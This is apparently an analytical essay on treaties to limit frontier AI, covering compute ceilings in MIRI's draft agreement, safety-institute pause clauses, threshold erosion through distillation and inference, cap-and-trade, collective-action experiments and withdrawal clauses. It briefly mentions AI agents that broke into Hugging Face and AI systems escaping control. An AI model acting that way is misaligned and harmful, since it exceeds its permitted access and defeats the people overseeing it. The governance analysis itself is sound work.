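The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set an equal ceiling of zero for the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Because the two countries started with different numbers of missiles, they had to destroy different numbers to comply.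 The Federation of American Scientists reports that inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States destroy 846.

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles, but both sides ended with none. A ceiling of zero also made a breach easy to prove. If the limit had been 500, an inspector who found one hidden missile would have had to find 500 more to prove a breach.

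Both countries finished the work by the 1 June 1991 deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that, from 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile. The United States withdrew in 2019, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used quotas. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan could have three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The treaty also listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap. Navies then competed in cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as an insult. Japan demanded equality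 and did not get it. In December 1934 it gave notice that it was terminating the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

The missile ban lasted about 31 years and the battleship quotas about 13. Two treaties from such different periods can't show that equal ceilings last longer, but China would probably object to AI quotas as Japan objected to the battleship quotas. Quotas based on present computing power would give the United States about seven times as much as China, and the Chinese government already objects to arrangements that hold other countries back. An equal ceiling would require the United States to give up more than China, as the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States, but the text would not rank one country above the other.

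An equal ceiling can be above zero. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear test to a yield of 150 kilotons. They did not cap the number of tests within that limit.

### One ceiling and one threshold: the MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that works like the 1974 treaty. It limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, and it gives no country a quota. It also adds a second, lower threshold for monitoring.

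| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10^22 FLOP** | Nothing |
| **10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** | A report in advance with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved methods only |
| **Above 10^24 FLOP** | No such runs, except for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars that the agreement's technical body authorises |
| **More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement** | No such runs |

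The last row covers models that are already too large. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them, so the draft only tries to limit how much people improve them.

Developers could evade these limits by training in secret. The draft therefore requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips at a declared site under monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. If developers get 40% of the maximum out of 16 chips, the time they need is:

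- 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second
- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. They calculate that it would take 7.3 days to pass the monitoring threshold and two years to break the ban. On either set of assumptions, someone with an undeclared but legal set of chips could pass the threshold within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

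All parties have the same duties to restrain AI, but only two have the power to run the agreement.

| | Every party | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Ban runs above the ceiling; report those above the threshold | Approve or refuse each reported run |
| **Chips** | Find and declare large clusters within 120 days; update the list every 90 days | Approve transfers of chip-making equipment; may limit world production of AI chips |
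| **Research** | Prohibit and punish research that brings superintelligence closer | Can veto the technical body's decisions on what counts |
| **Rules** | May recommend amendments | Adopt amendments by agreement between them |
| **Money** | Run a domestic enforcement agency | Pay the regular budget |

The United States and China would make up an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can respond quickly when the technology changes. But amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, so India, for example, would have to accept in advance that the United States and China could tighten India's limits without its vote. States usually consent to much less than this when they join a treaty.

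*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits on training but gives the decisions to a council of fifteen. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and all parties elect the other ten. All parties share the budget on a scale adapted from the one the UN uses for dues. India would have more say, but the council could outvote the United States and China, which would make the treaty harder for those two to accept. The parties could choose either council without changing the limits on training.

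The council may cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, to stop any country from building up a stockpile and then leaving. The draft doesn't divide this total among countries. If the council set the cap at five million chips and factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China planned to make seven million, nothing in the draft would determine who had to make fewer. The council would have to agree on that too, and either member could block a decision.

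### A treaty that lets safety institutes call a pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a compute threshold with no ceiling. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute must let public AI safety institutes examine the model at intervals during training. Auditors also check the developer's security and management. If the institutes decide the model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states must make sure its development pauses. Otherwise the developer can continue, however large the model is.

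The states' duty is clear once the institutes have decided, but the proposal does not settle whose decision counts if two institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to rely on its findings. An American institute would then judge most American models while working for a government that wants American companies to win. Scher and colleagues avoid this by requiring an inspector from the other country to sign off on each American or Chinese run. This protects each country from the other's leniency, but also lets it hold back a rival's harmless project.

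The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also lets the institutes set the threshold, which makes it easy to adjust. But governments would have to sign before they knew which of their companies the treaty covered, and they refused a similar request at Kyoto.

Scholefield and colleagues also collected the numbers in other laws and proposals, including Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal for a global cap on compute, a treaty draft by Tolga Bilge, and a licensing scheme by Robert Trager and others.

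| Proposal or law | Training compute (FLOP) | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| **Miotti and Wasil** | 10^21 | Regulation |
| | 10^24 | Only an international consortium may develop the model |
| **Scher and colleagues** | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| **Bilge** | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban |
| **Trager and others** | 10^24 | Developers need a licence |
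| **EU AI Act (2024)** | 10^25 | Developers must assess and limit systemic risks |
| **President Biden's executive order (2023, since revoked)** | 10^26 | Developers must report to the government |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Most of the researchers' proposals set lower thresholds and stricter rules than those governments have adopted. Governments have so far chosen thresholds that only a few companies reach, and the duties they attach allow those companies to continue their work.

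The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough or has enough users. An American developer that offers such a model in the EU has duties under these rules, but the American government does not.

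### Measuring capability, risk or revenue instead

Compute serves as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people fear. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A developer can, however, estimate a training run's compute before starting it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training.

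A capability threshold makes duties depend on the result of a test. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's observation that such tests are better at ruling out danger than at showing it. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help someone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them all may not be able to help either, because building a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Righetti suggests tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would take a long time, and the developer would already have the model. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe, although Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify that.

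A risk threshold sets a maximum probability of harm. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. Engineers can estimate this because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI system escapes control, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold.

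Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because companies already have to keep accounts. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the cost of compliance. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford safety work, but it does not measure the danger the developer creates, since a military laboratory or a start-up funded by investors may have no revenue at all.

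### How a compute limit wears out

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by two thirds each year. If this continued for three years after an agreement set its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, a capability that first required the full 10^24 FLOP would require only about 3.7 × 10^22.

| Years since the agreement | What a run at the ceiling would have cost at the start (FLOP) | Ceiling that would keep capability constant (FLOP) |
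|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| **1** | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| **2** | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| **3** | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

After three years, a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 27 times the permitted compute at the start. The limit on chips would weaken just as fast. Sixteen H100s would need about 67 days to do what had once taken them five years. To keep that time at five years, an agreement would have to ban ownership of even a single unmonitored H100.

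The rate is uncertain. The 2024 study behind the threefold estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues, gave a range from a halving every 14 months to one every 5 months, which over three years is a factor of about 6 to about 150. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the rate had reached fourfold a year, or a factor of 64 over three years. Later that year Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested individual improvements and concluded that much of the measured progress appears only in large models. For small models they found a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. If they are right, a low ceiling loses its effect more slowly than a high one.

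Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. For this reason, they propose restricting research as well as training, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Research is also much harder to detect than a data centre.

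Developers can also avoid a training limit, as navies avoided the limits on battleships by building cruisers. One way is to use more compute for inference, which means running a finished model. Since 2024 developers have obtained better answers by letting models work longer on each question, and they can also run many copies at once. A limit on training would not have reduced the number of agents that broke into Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that governments should stop training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous merely to run, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use too.

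Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a piece of text). Training an existing 30-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers therefore takes about 6 × 30 billion × 5 billion, or 9 × 10^20, FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft, and 16 H100s could do it in under two days. The small model would not gain all of the large one's abilities, but it could gain much of a particular skill. The ceiling still helps if it prevents anyone from training a dangerous large model that could be copied.

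### Revising and combining thresholds

Most proposals answer these objections with a procedure for changing the number. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, recommend a review as often as every couple of months. At threefold progress a year, a limit would be three times too loose after a year, but updating it every two months would keep the error to about 20%.

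There is also disagreement about whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it still covers only a few of the largest models. Scher and colleagues would need theirs to fall if algorithms improve, because they tie it to a level of danger. Each approach is reasonable for its purpose, but a single threshold can't serve both. A threshold based on danger will gradually cover more developers, including some that never considered themselves to be at the frontier.

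In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Requiring both to approve changes prevents either country from loosening the limits alone, but it also lets either one block a lasting tightening. An agreement could instead make tightening the default, lowering the ceiling by a fixed percentage every year unless the council voted otherwise. Governments would then know in advance what they were accepting, and the limit would not become outdated during a deadlock.

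Combining several measures also helps, but the effect depends on whether a model must meet one condition or all of them. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has no revenue, and another trains a smaller model that does very well on a test of weapons knowledge. A rule that requires both high compute and high revenue, like California's, covers neither. A rule that requires either high compute or a high test score covers both, and would also cover a distilled model if anyone tested it, but it includes more harmless models too. Scholefield and colleagues use compute as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, and allow the institutes to add other measures. Errors do much less harm in a filter than in a ban, because a harmless model above the line would be examined and could then go ahead.

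### Tradable allowances

Parties can also trade parts of their quotas in a cap-and-trade system, as countries did under the Kyoto Protocol. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a system for AI companies. They want it to save electricity and help smaller firms compete, and safety is not its main purpose. It would cover only inference, because they think a cap on all AI development would harm research.

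Each company would receive its allowances free of charge, according to the formula

A = O × B × C

Here O is the company's output in operations, B is the benchmark for electricity use per operation, and C is a correction factor. C is normally 1, but a regulator could lower it, for example, for a company that runs on coal power.

Suppose that companies X and Y each perform 100 units of operations, the benchmark is 1 unit of electricity per operation, and C is 1. Each receives 100 allowances. X needs only 0.8 units of electricity per operation, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. Y needs 1.25 units per operation, so it is 25 allowances short. If it buys X's 20, it is still 5 short and must become more efficient or perform fewer operations.

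The formula rewards efficiency, but it doesn't fix a total. If X and Y both double their operations, their output in the formula doubles, and they eventually receive 400 allowances between them instead of 200. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute than they do now, but the proof assumes a fixed price for allowances. In their model, a company's use depends on what an operation costs it (*a*), the price of the right to perform one (*b*), and how quickly extra compute stops improving results (*k*):

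- use without trading = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))
- use with trading = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the operation itself, use falls by about 29%. The number of allowances the company receives appears in neither line. It determines who pays whom, but only the price reduces use. In a real market the price would depend on how scarce allowances were. If regulators issued too many, as negotiators did for Russia and Ukraine at Kyoto, the price could fall close to zero, and the allowances would then barely reduce use.

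The scheme would become an international division of duties if states held the allowances. Governments would first have to agree on a fixed total and on each state's quota, an agreement that Bornstein and Bedi's formula does not require. Each state would then divide its quota among its own companies and answer to the other states for any excess. A country with few data centres could earn money by selling allowances, which would give it a reason to join. But the largest buyers and sellers might be rivals, and a government that fears another's models may refuse to sell to it at any price.

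Trading compute could make a safe division dangerous. Suppose three states, A, B and C, each have 20 units of training compute, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon takes 25 units to train. None of them can train one. If C sells 10 units to A, the total is still 60, but A now has 30 units and can train the dangerous model. States that wanted to trade compute would therefore also need an equal ceiling on any single training run, set below 25 units.

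## Duties that depend on what other parties do

The value of one party's effort depends on what the others do, in a way that varies with the goal. For example, B and C can cover A's unpaid share of a safety fund, but they cannot make up for a model that A trains in breach of a ceiling. This affects what each party should owe and whether a party can reasonably make its own duty conditional on the others doing theirs.

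### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three kinds of collective good in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). For many goods, people's contributions add up. But on a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along one stretch of coast, everyone's safety depends on the lowest dike, because that is where the sea comes in. And when several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cuts in emissions add up. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful mission.

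Suppose five parties make efforts of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1.

| Kind of good | What decides the outcome | Outcome | If the weakest party adds 2 | If the strongest party adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | The total | 25 | 27 | 27 |
| **Weakest link** | The smallest effort | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Best shot** | The largest effort | 9 | 9 | 11 |

A halt on dangerous AI development is close to a weakest-link good, since one developer that carries on can endanger everyone. Research on how to control AI is closer to a best-shot good, because a method that one laboratory discovers can serve all the others. Shared testing capacity is the sum of what each party contributes, at least if testers in one country can do the work of testers in another. Blomquist and colleagues classify AI goals similarly, treating basic monitoring wherever AI is developed or deployed as a weakest-link problem and a breakthrough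 in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as a best-shot problem.

### Five states that each keep their word nine times in ten

If each of five states does its part with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the results differ greatly across the three goals.

- **Halt:** all five comply with probability 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.
- **Testing:** if each state owes 20 testers, the average number who turn up is 90 out of 100.
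- **Research:** even if each state's laboratory has only a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

Suppose a halt holds only if every participating state complies, and each state decides independently. With five states, each must comply with probability 0.98 for the halt to hold with probability 0.9. If twenty states each comply with probability 0.9, the halt holds with probability 0.12. But states watch one another, so their choices are unlikely to be independent. If five states each comply with probability 0.9, the probability that the halt holds could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on how closely their failures coincide.

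Trust matters more for a halt than for the other two goals. Suppose a complete halt is worth 10 to each of the five states, an incomplete one is worth nothing, and taking part lowers a state's payoff by 6. A state that is certain that the other four will comply gains 4 by joining. If each of them complies independently with probability 0.9, all four do so with probability 0.66, and joining brings 6.6 − 6 = 0.6 on average. At 0.85, the probability that all four comply falls to 0.52 and joining brings 5.2 − 6 = −0.8, so a small loss of confidence is enough to make every state stay out.

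These payoffs favor cooperation more than those in the two-party table, where A did better by cheating whatever B did. Here a state that trusts the others to comply has no reason to cheat, because it would destroy a benefit worth 10 to save 6, so "I will if you all will" accurately describes its interests.

### Which duties suit which goal

When a collective commitment is a total made up of the parties' contributions, they can divide it by any formula they agree on. Shares can be unequal, parties can trade them, and a rich state can cover a poor state's share.

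For a weakest-link goal, the natural duty is the same minimum for every party that could cause the goal to fail. Doing more than the minimum adds nothing, so spare effort should go to helping the party most likely to fall short. Suppose a halt requires five states to comply, each independently of the others. Four comply with probability 0.98, and the fifth, which has too few inspectors, with probability 0.6. The halt then holds with probability 0.55. Making one reliable state certain to comply would raise this only to 0.56, while paying for inspectors who bring the fifth state up to 0.9 would raise it to 0.83. Conditional duties also suit weakest-link goals, because restraint that others don't match is mostly wasted.

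For a best-shot goal, the most capable laboratories do the work, the other parties help fund it, and whichever laboratory succeeds has a duty to share the result. Funding several laboratories makes sense because nobody knows in advance which will succeed, but each additional laboratory helps less than the one before. If each has an independent 0.3 chance of success, adding a second raises the probability that at least one succeeds by 21 percentage points, while adding a fifth raises it by 7. Making these duties conditional on what other laboratories do would be a mistake, because a laboratory that waits for the others to start delays a discovery it could have made alone.

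### Objections to the classification

A state with no advanced chips cannot break a halt, so the calculation should count only states that could train a dangerous model. There may be two such states today, and if each independently complies with probability 0.9, both comply with probability 0.81. The number of such states will grow if algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Partial compliance also helps, because if four of five developers stop, the fifth may need years to get as far as all five would have got by competing, and the others can use that time. The more valuable this delay is, the more each party's compliance adds to the benefit of a halt, even if others do not comply.

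A party could also gain by cheating on a halt. If the last developer still training gets a decisive military or commercial lead, the payoffs are again those of the two-party table, and trust alone will not sustain the agreement. Governments that think "whoever wins SI wins" see the problem this way.

Safety research depends on the single best effort only until a method is discovered. Every developer then has to use the method, and one that refuses can still cause a disaster, so adoption is a weakest-link problem. Sharing safety research can also be awkward when it makes AI more capable. Countries' testing capacities can't simply be added together if each safety institute can run its most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. In that case, extra testers in Britain would do little to make up for a shortage in China.

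### Playing for a joint target

Economists have tested some of these ideas by paying students to play games in which a group can lose money if its members contribute too little. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability announced at the start.

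| Chance of losing everything | Average left if everyone pays €20 | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At low risk, failing was the sensible choice. The result in the 90% row is more worrying, because paying left each student five times as well off, yet half of the groups still missed the target, though only narrowly. Nobody had assigned the students a share. An equal split of €20 each was obvious, but if one student paid nothing, the other five had to pay €24 each or lose almost everything.

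In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten contribute chips to avoid a catastrophe. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200. A later article, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, sums up this line of experiments. Groups that know the threshold usually avoid catastrophe. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost certain, although people still contribute more than they would if there were no threshold.

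Much of the collapse occurs because uncertainty about the threshold makes each contribution less valuable to the player making it. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, one more chip saves every player from a large loss. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which may be worth less to the player than the chip. AI resembles the second case because nobody knows how much compute or capability makes a model uncontrollable. Governments can agree on a ceiling, but each will suspect that going slightly over it would do no harm.

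### Does reviewing each other's pledges help?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, modelled the Paris Agreement with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. Each extra chip in that range was therefore worth €0.45 to each player, with €0.05 from the payment and €0.40 from a two-percentage-point drop in the risk of losing €20. The extra chip was worth €2.25 to the group as a whole, but contributing an expensive one cost the player €1.

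Each group chose a joint target, then each player pledged an amount, and then the players contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end, and it cost nobody any money.

In every version, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. Grading raised the targets and, through them, the pledges, but had little effect on contributions. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when players knew that grades would come at the end. This reduced the probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. Players graded themselves higher than others graded them.

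The groups that did well gave more from the start. In the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips, players gave 12.6 chips each in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer. The low-contributing groups also had more free riders, averaging 1.7 per group against 0.1 in the high-contributing groups. After seeing a free rider, players who had been willing to cooperate cut their own contributions. The pledges were worth making, since no group did well without high ones, but many players pledged a lot and gave little.

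### One number for everybody

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating. Members of groups of four could make commitments before contributing to a common project, and anyone could refuse to take part. The members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from cooperating. In the individual version, each participant chose only their own commitment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In the complex version, the participants had to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each of them, as governments attempted at Kyoto. In the uniform version, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all participants.

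| Version | Took part | Average commitment, % of the best possible | Average contribution, % of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | 83% | 40 | 45 |
| **Complex** | 88% | 33 | 48 |
| **Uniform** | 82% | 73 | 83 |

These are the results with enforceable commitments. The uniform version also did best when nobody could enforce anything.

The rule that each party owes the lowest amount proposed explains the result. Suppose four parties propose 10, 8, 7 and 4, so each owes 4. If the party that proposed 4 raises its proposal to 5, it contributes one more unit and gets four, one from each party. The others can propose high figures without the risk of contributing that much alone. In the complex version, groups that agreed on a list reached 87% of the best possible commitment, but only 43% of the negotiations ended in agreement, because each participant preferred a list on which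 the others contributed more.

Under a similar rule for AI, each government would propose a ceiling on training runs, and the loosest proposal would apply to everyone. The United States and China would then have a reason to propose strict ceilings, since each would be tightening the other's limit along with its own. But the least worried government would set everyone's limit.

*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) tested the idea in a more realistic setting. Student clubs at six German and Swiss universities each ran two one-day conferences, in which ten delegates represented countries such as China, India and Saudi Arabia. Delegates negotiated individual emission cuts at one conference and a single carbon price at the other. They set equally ambitious global goals in both cases, but the individual cuts fell short of them. The carbon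 price produced significantly larger cuts by 2050, and more countries joined.

The organisers told delegates in the carbon-price conferences that earlier talks had already settled on a uniform price and that a border tax would come with it. Real negotiators would first have to agree on both, and the border tax may explain some of the extra participation. In both kinds of conference, the organisers kept payments to poorer countries off the agenda, although such payments often determine whether those countries accept a uniform rule.

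### From students to states

The experimenters assigned students to versions at random, so they can attribute the change in behaviour to the change in rules. No one can do this for Kyoto and Paris, which differed in many other ways. Many students also contributed more than self-interest alone would justify, as long as others did too, which shows that people don't always free-ride when it would benefit them.

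These experiments give little idea of how large the effects would be among governments. Barrett and Dannenberg note that their players could see exactly what everyone had given and that all chips were comparable, unlike countries' climate pledges. Their groups had five members, and free-riding usually gets worse in larger groups. Governments, unlike the students, also answer to voters and companies and may fear that another party will use the money it saves to build weapons. However, diplomats can talk for years, while most laboratory players cannot talk at all. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and where they thought it was heading, although determined free riders ignored the messages.

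### Binding nobody until enough have joined

Under a minimum participation clause, a treaty binds no state until enough states have ratified it. A state can therefore ratify early without the risk of being bound alone.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Kyoto Protocol (1997)** | 55 parties, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Just over 7 years |
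| **Paris Agreement (2015)** | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 11 months |
| **Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996)** | All of 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

A clause of this kind gives power to the party that is hardest to replace. The United States produced about 36% of the developed countries' emissions in 1990, and Russia about 17%. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, the remaining countries could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia. Russia delayed ratification until late 2004 and meanwhile obtained European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

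The test-ban treaty goes furthest, because it cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it. These are states that had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s. Even if each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be 41%. Nine ratifications are now missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Requiring every listed state to ratify made sense for a weakest-link goal, because few governments want to give up testing while a rival continues. The delay has done less harm than it might have, since only North Korea is known to have tested between 1999 and 2025.

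A threshold set as a percentage of computing power would work badly for AI. China received only about a tenth of the computing power installed since 2022, so an agreement could reach 80% without it, and only a threshold above 90% would require both China and the United States. A short list of required parties would be simpler. It could name the United States, China and the few places that make advanced chips, and other states could join later.

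### Small steps that the other side can match

Two rivals can also divide a large concession into small ones. In the payoff table for two parties, a party that showed restraint gave up 6, and both parties gained 4 from it. Suppose A and B split this concession into ten steps, so that a party gives up 0.6 with each step and both parties gain 0.4. If A takes the first step and B does not, A has a net loss of 0.2 and stops, whereas it would have lost 2 by making the whole concession at once. B gains 0.4 by cheating once but gives up the 2 it would have earned over all ten steps. The method is weakest at the last step, because a party that cheats then has no later gains to lose.

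In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures. The two sides avoided the delay of negotiating a treaty, but they had not agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. AI companies could take some steps in the same way, such as delaying a release by a month or admitting one more outside tester. They could not publish a model's weights in small, reversible steps, because nobody can recall the copies once they are in circulation.

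### Raising the cost of staying outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its parties to stop buying those chemicals from non-parties and later to stop selling to them. Parties also had to ban imports from non-parties of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would have had fewer trading partners for these goods as others joined. Every member of the United Nations is now a party, partly because of the trade rules and partly because substitutes became cheap and a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

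MIRI proposes similar pressure to support its draft agreement. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to non-members and would ban AI services developed in those countries, so that careless companies could not undercut careful ones. States that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would get help with costs. These restrictions could work because few companies make the essential equipment and parts. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies dominate the market for the memory those chips need.

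How well MIRI's plan works depends on which countries stay out. If the United States and China both joined, a country that refused to join would find it very hard to build a frontier cluster. If the United States stayed out, the members would be boycotting the country whose companies design most of the chips. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually let an outsider develop advanced AI with few chips, though it expects this to take many years.

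If sanctions failed, the coalition could attack a non-member's computer systems and finally seize or destroy its hardware. A non-member would have broken no promise, so the coalition would need another legal justification for the attack. MIRI cites the pressure on North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, so its case is a discouraging precedent for AI, where a single failure could be fatal.

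### Leaving an agreement

States join more readily if they can leave, but a right to leave on short notice weakens everyone's trust in a halt. A state that has stockpiled chips could withdraw just when its departure would do the most damage.

| Treaty | When a party may leave | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | Extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many states dispute that it validly left |
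| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)** | The same | 6 months | United States in 2002 |
| **Paris Agreement (2015)** | After three years, for any reason | 1 year | United States in 2020 and 2026 |
| **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017)** | Extraordinary events, but not during a war it is fighting | 12 months | Nobody |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed but that another state might still catch up. In his scenario, that state acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice as soon as construction started would be free of the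 limit by the time the other state could begin training. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in one survey had longer notice periods.

MIRI's draft instead keeps a departing state under obligations for twelve months, during which it must help neutralise its own chip clusters. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant to protect a signatory from a country outside the agreement, whereas MIRI wants to protect the remaining signatories from the one that leaves. If an agreement included every country capable of frontier training, the main danger would be a signatory leaving, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

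Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can normally leave only if the others consent or if the parties meant to allow withdrawal. It can also cite a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might cover an outsider with a real chance of overtaking the signatories. That seems doubtful if the negotiators had discussed this possibility, because they would then have foreseen it.

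### Deciding when the limits can loosen

A party may also want an agreement to end because the agreement has succeeded. Finke examined the exit clauses of major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none defines success. This gap matters more for AI, because a permanent ceiling would forgo benefits as well as avoid risks.

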